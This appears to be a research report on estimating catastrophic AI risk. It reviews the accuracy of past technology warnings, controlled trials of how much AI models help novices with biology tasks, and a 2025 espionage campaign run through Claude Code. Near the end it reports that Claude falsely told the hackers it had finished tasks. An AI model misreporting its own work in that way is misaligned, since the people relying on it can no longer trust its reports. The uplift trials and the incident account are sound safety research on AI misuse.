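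Their cyber figures are also highly uncertain even before AI is considered. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. They then assume illustrative values for the effect of AI. They give no number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin, and use the formula only to list what is missing, which is more useful than making up a figure.

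### Testing a model against attacks that never came

Insurers can check a flood model against past floods. Jackson and colleagues see no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can validate such a model without outcomes to compare it with, and the model is meant to help avoid those outcomes. The 1975 reactor study had the same problem, and it took decades of reactor operation and three accidents to find out how good it was.

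The workshop suggested some partial checks. An analyst can vary an uncertain input and see whether the conclusion changes, since an error in an input that hardly affects the answer matters little. If different groups of experts produce different totals but agree on which factors matter most, the structure of the model is at least consistent. Analysts can also test single steps, for example by comparing an estimate of how much AI helps novices at one task with a trial in which novices attempt it with and without AI. None of these checks covers correlations between steps or steps that nobody thought of.

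Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but still rank the same defence above another, and that ranking is often what a government needs to know. Similar results are strong evidence only if the models could have been wrong for different reasons. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified", and models that share this error can produce similar results that are all wrong. Modelling the links between inputs properly takes a lot of work, because the number of possible pairs rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten, and experts would have to guess the strength of most of those links.

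Some participants thought current models give lower bounds on the risk, because they include only selected scenarios. That is true only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high, and a panel of worried experts could overestimate them.

Predictions about common harms can be tested over time. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from AI-assisted attacks and the yearly figures show no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model. A tenfold rise in cybercrime would be hard to miss. A 50% rise would go unnoticed unless somebody measured the damage the same way every year, because the baseline could be $100 billion or $1 trillion.

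## How past warnings about technology turned out

Nobody can yet check a model of an AI catastrophe against a real one, but many past warnings about new technologies have had decades to come true. An analyst could in principle collect many of them, calculate what share were right, and use that as the starting probability for the next one. Few researchers have tried this, and their results depend heavily on what they decided to count.

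### Thirty-one health scares

In 1977, Edward Lawless published a collection of episodes in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. His team found more than 200 that had occurred since the Second World War and picked 45 for detailed study. Lawless wanted the 45 to be representative, but the team followed no strict rules in choosing them. It left out routine accidents and fires, dangerous working conditions, and nearly everything to do with government security.

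In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists some of them, including warnings about DDT, thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and the flavouring MSG. Mazur recorded what an attentive newspaper reader could have noticed at the outset: who first raised the alarm, what biases its main backers had, and how the press covered it. He then used 30 more years of science to judge whether each warning had been true, and looked for early signs that separated the true ones from the rest.

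Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. The source was the best early sign of whether a warning was true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups, so fewer than half of the latter were true. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health threats. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, quotes his finding that hyped warnings "were no more or less likely to be valid" than those the media treated routinely.

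Both signs fail in the most famous case, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about DDT in *Silent Spring*. Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. By these signs her warning should have looked weak, but she was right that DDT was harming wildlife. Hindsight may also have made the signs look clearer than they were, because anyone who rereads the early reports on thalidomide already knows the outcome.

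Thirty-one cases are too few to estimate precisely how often warnings prove true. Eighteen of them did, or 58%, but even if the cases were a random sample of all health warnings, the 95% interval would run from about 41% to 74%. The sample was not random, because all the cases had made the news. A reviewer in the journal *Choice* pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that got no hype and no response and later proved true. Including those would raise the share of true warnings, while including all the worries that specialists quietly dropped would lower it.

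### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full proof is no reason to put off protection against serious harm, often say that it leads to regulations against dangers that do not exist. The European Environment Agency invited industry to submit examples for a book on early warnings, but no suitable ones emerged. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's next volume. They found 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm.

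They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. To judge the evidence they went first to international scientific panels, then to national ones, and to journal articles if there was no panel. Only four of the 88 cases passed:

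| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Authentic false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

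The other three real cases are the American swine flu programme of 1976, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, which it did, but with little damage.

The number of false alarms depends on the definition. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it fails the first condition because health authorities kept recommending the vaccine. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the total from four to 15, or 17% of the cases. That would be an overcount, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, the total would be 36 (41%), or 47 (53%) with the unregulated alarms included. Counting only warnings that were foolish when they were made might reduce the total to zero, since Hansen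 and Tickner defend most of the original decisions as reasonable on the evidence of the time.

The standard of proof is also higher for harmlessness than for risk. Showing with high confidence that something is harmless is very difficult, and Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. A case could count as a real risk on much less evidence. Acid rain qualified because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although the American government's assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected. Under this rule, a critic who had said that the danger was real but greatly exaggerated would be counted as wrong.

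In an earlier version of the review, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Their count does not support this, because they examined complaints about regulation and found that most of the complaints were poor. To learn how often precaution is mistaken, they would have had to start with a list of precautionary measures and count how many turned out to be unnecessary. The later chapter adds that false positives are rare compared with missed warnings, but many of those missed warnings came from the agency's first volume, which included only missed warnings.

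The two projects also disagree about individual cases. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false alarms on their list to Mazur's book, and they accepted none as authentic. They classed two, mercury in fish and MSG, as real risks, and the cranberry scare as undecided. If two of Mazur's 13 mistaken warnings were counted as correct, the share of correct warnings in his sample would rise from 58% to 65%.

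The 1976 swine flu scare was a false alarm that looked sensible beforehand. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One theory held that big epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1977, and experts said that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal, but the minutes record no real discussion of the idea.

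About 40 million Americans received the injection, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme.

### Why technology panics resemble each other

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Many parents today would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses Preston's study to introduce a four-stage pattern that she also finds in the reactions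 to comic books, television, video games and social media.

1. **Panic creation.** A new technology takes up a growing share of young people's time, and adults link it to something that already worries them, such as teenage violence. Many people also assume that technology changes society in ways nobody can control.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by taking up the worry, then pass the search for answers to scientists. Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself in 1954 by investigating comics.
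3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers lack a theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms children in general. Only later do they ask which children, which content and which direction the cause runs in.
4. **No progress, new panic.** Before the research can guide policy, a newer technology arrives and everyone's attention moves to it.

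The cycle explains how a panic can grow around a harmless technology, but it would work the same way for a harmful one. If people are about as likely to panic over a harmless technology as over a harmful one, then by Bayes' rule the panic should barely change an analyst's estimate of the probability of harm. This fits well with Mazur's finding that, in his cases, the hype around a warning was unrelated to whether the warning was true.

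The fourth stage makes it hard to count these panics as false alarms, because they mostly ended when people turned to other subjects, without a finding that the technology was safe. Television and comic books drew attention away from radio before psychologists had settled how radio affected children. A government task force blamed television for contributing to violence even though important earlier studies had found that it did not make children more aggressive. Orben expects genuinely harmful technologies to appear eventually and wants researchers to be able to spot them quickly.

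She and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University have since argued that companies use the slow pace of research to resist regulation, the University of Cambridge reports. Some products change every day, so a study can be out of date before researchers finish it. If they are right, future panics are also likely to end without an answer.

### "People have always worried"

The Technology Liberation Front, a blog on technology policy, concluded from dozens of its own articles on panics that critics worry about the same problems every time and only the technology changes. Orben's history supports this observation. But the similarity is in the worries, and anyone judging whether a technology is dangerous also has to compare the technologies.

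People who make this argument usually support it with a list of failed warnings, and one of the best known is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Such a list can't show how often warnings fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. The review may also be a poor list of failures. Hansen and Tickner attribute 28 of their 88 cases at least partly to it, and they judged six of the 28 to be real risks and only two to be authentic false positives.

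People who worry about technology also have lists of past warnings that support their view. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings* tells the stories of experts who foresaw disasters and were ignored. According to the blog Bayesian Investor (2018), the pair were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but did not convincingly explain how they did it. Suppose that out of 100 warnings, 60 were true and 40 false. A sceptic could fill a book with the 40, and an alarmist a longer one with the 60. Both books could be accurate, but readers of either couldn't tell from it that 60% of the warnings were true.

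In an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticizes a popular online thread which argued that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He considers several ways this "coffeepocalypse" argument might work. If it is only meant to show that a worry can be wrong, it refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and hardly anyone is. If it is meant to support a general rule that people worry too much, it needs evidence that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, because people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Alexander thinks nobody has produced such evidence, and that doing so may be impossible in principle.

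The coffee story could also be weak evidence that adds up with others, depending on how the speaker found it. If a warning picked at random from history proved false, that would be slight evidence in favour of calm. A warning chosen because it had failed is almost no evidence, since everybody already knew that at least one such warning existed. Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it does not make superintelligence any more likely than other things experts have called impossible.

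A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten suggests the best reply to Scott Alexander, which is that people who argue by analogy should at least use close analogies. Coffee is a poor match for AI, but that is an objection to the example, not to the method. If someone collected all the warnings that closely resembled the new one, without knowing how each had ended, the share that proved false would be a good reason to worry more or less. Mazur's book shows that this is possible for at least one kind of warning, so Alexander is too pessimistic about the evidence. But Mazur found slightly more true warnings than false ones, so the book doesn't support the coffee argument.

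The coffee story is also a fair answer to a different claim, that worry about AI must have some basis because so many people share it. The story is a well-known case of worry that was widespread and needless.

### Disasters that people may have prevented

If people act on a true warning, they may prevent the disaster, and the warning can then look false. Counting these cases properly means estimating what would have happened without the precautions.

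The Year 2000 bug is the usual example. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Some faults that the repairs missed did cause harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But Italy, South Korea and many small businesses had prepared much less, and they also had few serious failures.

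That comparison is the best evidence that the warnings of general collapse were exaggerated, but it is imperfect because countries that prepared late often relied less on old mainframes and could install software that American and British suppliers had already corrected. Most likely, the fault was real and large organisations had to fix it, but many smaller ones could have waited to see what broke. A scorer who has to enter a single "true" or "false" cannot record this, because the warning that computers would misread dates was true, but the warning that power grids would fail and planes would crash was probably false even before the repairs.

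Strong evidence supports the warning about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The threat had no track record at that point. British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was dropping sharply every spring, and governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That same year, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest. Chlorine levels began to fall after CFC production did, and the hole has slowly started to heal.

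The chemistry of ozone is understood well enough to simulate a world in which CFC production kept growing. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues ran such a simulation and found that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Unlike with the Year 2000 bug, scientists also measured damage before the main precautions took effect. A 1994 book still called the danger a false alarm, so Hansen and Tickner included the ozone layer among their 88 cases, and they classed it as a real risk.

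### Choosing the comparable cases

Even with a complete and fairly scored list of past warnings, an analyst would still have to decide which ones resemble the new warning. Every event belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. This is the **reference class problem**, and more data does not solve it. A narrow class contains closer matches but fewer of them. For example, if 12 of Mazur's cases came from university scientists and nine of those were true, the rate for that class would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 91%. A broad class gives a more stable estimate, but its cases may have little to do with the new warning.

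The swine flu experts had a narrow reference class with an alarming base rate, since every new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. But there had been only a handful of such strains, and scientists mostly knew about them because of the epidemics. If a new strain had infected a few soldiers in 1920 and then died out, probably nobody would have identified it. Because the class left out harmless strains, the base rate would have been close to 100% even if most new strains never caused an epidemic.

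Suppose psychologists at a respected university report that AI companion apps, chatbots that act as friends, are making teenagers more depressed. A sceptic groups this report with five earlier fears about the effects of new media on the young, which concerned novels, radio, comic books, television and video games. If all five fears were false, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 7 chance (14%) that the sixth is true. A colleague groups the report with public warnings that a new product damages health, and uses Mazur's figure of 58%. Both choices are defensible, because a companion app is both a pastime for the young and a product said to have made people ill.

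Suppose they then read the study and agree that its results would be four times as likely if the apps were harmful as if they were harmless. The sceptic's odds that the apps are harmful go from 1:6 to 4:6, a probability of 40%, and the colleague's go from 18:13 to 72:13, or 85%. Although they agree about the evidence, the sceptic still thinks the apps are probably harmless and the colleague is fairly sure they are harmful. To bring the sceptic up to 85%, the results would have to be about 33 times as likely if the apps were harmful as if they were harmless.

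Averaging the two starting points would hide the disagreement, so it is more useful to examine the assumptions behind each class. The sceptic's zero out of five is uncertain because those fears faded without a verdict. If even one of them, say the fear about violent television, was partly right, Laplace's rule gives 2 in 7, and the starting probability doubles to 29%. The weakness of the colleague's class is that many of Mazur's cases concern drugs, chemicals and radiation, which can harm the body directly, while a chatbot would have to act through what it writes and what a teenager does with it. The colleague also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If the starting probability is already higher because the warning comes from university scientists, only the strength of their study's results counts as further evidence, not the study's existence.

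No class of past warnings closely resembles the warning that AI could cause human extinction. The warnings Mazur studied were about products and practices that people were already exposed to, so when one was true, the resulting illnesses could eventually be counted. Coxon and Hubinger's warning is about a kind of system that nobody has built, and if it proved true, no one would survive to measure the harm.

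## Controlled experiments on whether AI helps people do harm

Researchers can test one part of the threat, whether AI makes people better at the work an attacker would have to do, but they can't run an experiment on whether AI will cause an epidemic. They give two groups a harmless version of the attacker's work, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. Most of these trials concern biology, because of the worry that chatbots could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus.

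**Uplift** is how much a tool improves people's success at a task. If 10% succeed without it and 15% with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. **Marginal risk** is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing means allow. It depends on uplift, but also on which task the technology helps with, because a small improvement at the step where most attackers fail can add more risk than doubling success at a task they never need. It also depends on how many people would try, which a trial with volunteers can't measure.

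### What a control group adds

Developers usually start by testing a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a score like this doesn't measure how much the model would help a person do harm. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. Someone who gets a right answer might have found it with a search engine anyway, or might still make mistakes carrying out the experiment. A trial with a control group accounts for all of these possibilities because it compares what people achieve with and without the model. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average in talent and diligence, so a large difference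 in results probably comes from the model.

A model can look dangerous when its output is tested alone, yet help people no more than web search does in a controlled trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 people with little scientific training wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased AI model from the start, another used only web search, and a third used web search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. In biology, they rated the model's own instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of cases, but the people who used it did not write materially better plans than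 those who used web search.

A difference counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the length of the grading scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who revised with it. Only radiological plans met this standard. The developer then retrained the model and tightened its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

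A trial's result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares novices using the company's unreleased Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, an open model already available to anyone. This comparison helps a company decide whether one more release would increase the risk. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, a large change can go unnoticed. Ten models that each raise the success rate by a tenth would together multiply it by 2.6. Reflection's trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and it involved no laboratory work.

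### The first trials

One of two 2024 studies that shaped the early debate came from RAND, an American research institute. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues recount that the difference in the plans' viability had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

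OpenAI's study had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat, with and without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND's teams had used public models, which sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Both studies evaluated written answers or plans and included no laboratory work.

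### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of practical work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

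Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked independently in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask an expert for help. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

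Together, the five tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Three were core tasks, and before the trial began the researchers registered the completion of all three as their main measure.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
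| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Five people finished the core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models multiplying it by about two and a half.

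AI looked more helpful on the separate tasks. People with models were ahead on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where the p-value of 0.059 just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without. That difference was significant, but it was one of several comparisons, and the others found no significant difference. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

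Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

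Summaries of the trial don't always match the paper. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts 16 of 17 steps instead of the paper's 21 of 22. It also gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which is the paper's interval around a combined estimate of 1.3 for finishing the three core tasks.

Active Site explains the low completion rate by treating the chance of finishing all three core tasks as the product of the chances of finishing each one. But multiplying the internet group's rates gives 1.2%, while 6.6% of the group finished all three. The tasks were not independent, because capable people tended to succeed at more than one and nobody could try to produce the virus before growing cells. As with the three-step cyberattack, assuming independence underestimates the chance of finishing every step, here by a factor of more than five.

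Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to AI models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Larger effects at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger effect. Their 57 participants were also novices in biology, but they worked on a computer, answering difficult questions and solving design problems that could take up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had used the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but this comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per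 question.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critique published on Substack, points out that the ratio of four reflects a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%. People with models still got most of the answers wrong. The gain of 12 percentage points is close to the 13.5-point lead that people with models had at growing cells in the laboratory trial. The ratio in that trial was only 1.25 because more than half of the internet group could already grow cells. The two trials therefore disagree less than their ratios suggest.

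The computer-based trial also had a looser design. Ten participants alternated between working with and without models, while the other 47 typically did one task each. Most people who did the written tasks were hourly staff with no reward for good answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to trust that the staff didn't cheat, but it also gave the staff little reason to persist with hard questions when they had no AI to help.

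In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with much better qualified people. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Nobody carried out the procedures. Graders checked each one for 18 critical failures, any of which would have stopped it from working. The twelve biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group's procedures were significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete one, and even the best had two critical failures.

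Averages from such small groups are unstable. In an earlier trial, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those who used its successor, though the earlier group could spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three.

Anthropic's later exercises had the same problem. In June, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, used Claude Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic considered this its strongest sign that a model might replace scarce expertise. But if all six pairs had been equally good, pairs with generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. In a similar exercise, reported in September in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists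 were slightly ahead. No team in either exercise worked without AI, so nobody knows how large the specialists' lead would have been without it.

### Why the results differ

The difference in tasks is the most likely explanation for the gap between the laboratory trial and the computer-based one. The age of the models cannot explain it, because both trials used models of the same generation, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Yet the Amazon trial also tested desk work and found no material uplift in biology. Its participants wrote long plans instead of answering questions with a known solution, and the standard for calling an improvement material was high.

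Laboratory work also includes steps that need no manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from Active Site's trial. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list before they could assemble DNA by hand. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, 56 seemed to have chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

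The models had often given bad advice at this point, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well were probably also better at the practical work. Manual skill was a real obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people who made workable choices still failed, but some of the apparent limit on novices was due to faults in the models.

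Users' training matters too, because they have to notice when a model is wrong. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In the June tests, chemists with more expertise got more out of the model. Novices may have the most to learn from a model, but they are the least able to tell which advice to ignore. This may be why models working alone in the computer-based trial often did better than novices using them.

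Safeguards also affect the results. Active Site and Anthropic both tested models without their usual safeguards, which is the right way to find out what an attacker could get if those safeguards failed. These tests are less informative about an ordinary subscriber, whom the safeguards might stop. But the safeguards might not stop much, since 89.6% of participants in the computer-based trial reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them.

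### What a null result can support

**Statistical power** is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected AI to give a clear advantage too. Few people in either group finished, so the trial had much less power than planned. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

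Bayes' rule shows roughly how much such a result should change someone's mind. A trial like this would find no significant difference about 95% of the time if models had no effect, and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 60%, only slightly above the 50% they started with. If the alternative were a tripling instead, the chance of no effect should rise to 78%. The exact counts are slightly stronger evidence against uplift, because the AI group did slightly worse, but they don't come close to ruling out a doubling.

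The trial therefore supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase novices' success at these laboratory tasks, but not that AI gives novices no help.

The finding also goes out of date quickly. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, each with several models, to check whether the quicker benchmarks predict anything. Adding a model costs little once the participants are in place. He accepts that this schedule would be unsafe for models that a company cannot withdraw after release, because a trial might reveal the danger too late.

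Nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with experts, who may matter more. Suppose a model multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.4. A novice's chance would rise from 6.6% to about 9%, while a trained scientist who already had a 50% chance would rise to 70%. The real multiplier for experts could be larger or smaller. Righetti expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

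Even a precise measurement of how much AI helps with a task would not establish how much it helps with an attack. Active Site's trial was easier than an attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and the virus was easier to make than a dangerous one such as influenza. But a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, work at night, ask friends for help or combine AI with other tools. Trials of attack plans have a different weakness. No one can ethically test whether a plan would work, so the graders' estimates of success are themselves forecasts about events that have never happened.

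### The sceptical reading

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded that popular fears about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They examined the concerns that chatbots would help people find information and plan attacks, and that specialised AI tools would help them design new biological agents. The research on both was young and often speculative, and many studies did not explain their methods well. They recommended examining every stage from an idea to a harmful release, since help with one stage may achieve little if an attacker cannot complete another.

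This was a fair description of the evidence in 2024, when the main trials had found no significant effect. It is now less accurate for desk work, where Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic both measured significant uplift. It still largely holds for practical laboratory work, because the results of the one large trial are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Later evidence best supports the advice to study the whole chain. Anthropic's biologists improved their procedures but still left fatal errors in them, which would not have been visible in an average score across steps.

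Sceptics often add that the dangerous information is already on the internet. Anthropic replies that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a sufficiently advanced model could help someone whose experiment has just gone wrong, which a website cannot do. This is a good reason to run trials, but it doesn't establish what the results will be. Participants in Active Site's trial preferred YouTube even though they had such an assistant for eight weeks.

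Another common reassurance is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on it in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's trial partly supports this view. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. But fewer than one in five of that group managed either of the other two core tasks, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle to completing the whole sequence.

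Automation could lower that obstacle without making anyone more skilled. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the machines that run them. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of the breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells. Nobody has yet measured how much such a system would help a novice.

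## First incidents and the record of real use

Criminals and spies do not take part in trials, so researchers learn how much AI helps them mainly by catching them using it. Hacking has the richest field evidence, because attackers can try a new tool within hours and the computers they attack sometimes keep logs. Even for hacking, most of what the public knows about the first cases comes from companies that sell AI or protection against it.

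### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the targets included technology and finance companies, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

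Many security specialists were unimpressed. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray (2025) explains that investigators who report a break-in usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces. Anthropic published none, so no other organisation could find out whether it had been a victim too.

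This makes the report hard to check, but it could still be true. Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do, which no outside investigator could. It also disclosed things that made its product look worse. Claude often told the hackers it had completed tasks when it had not, and they got into only a few of the 30 organisations.

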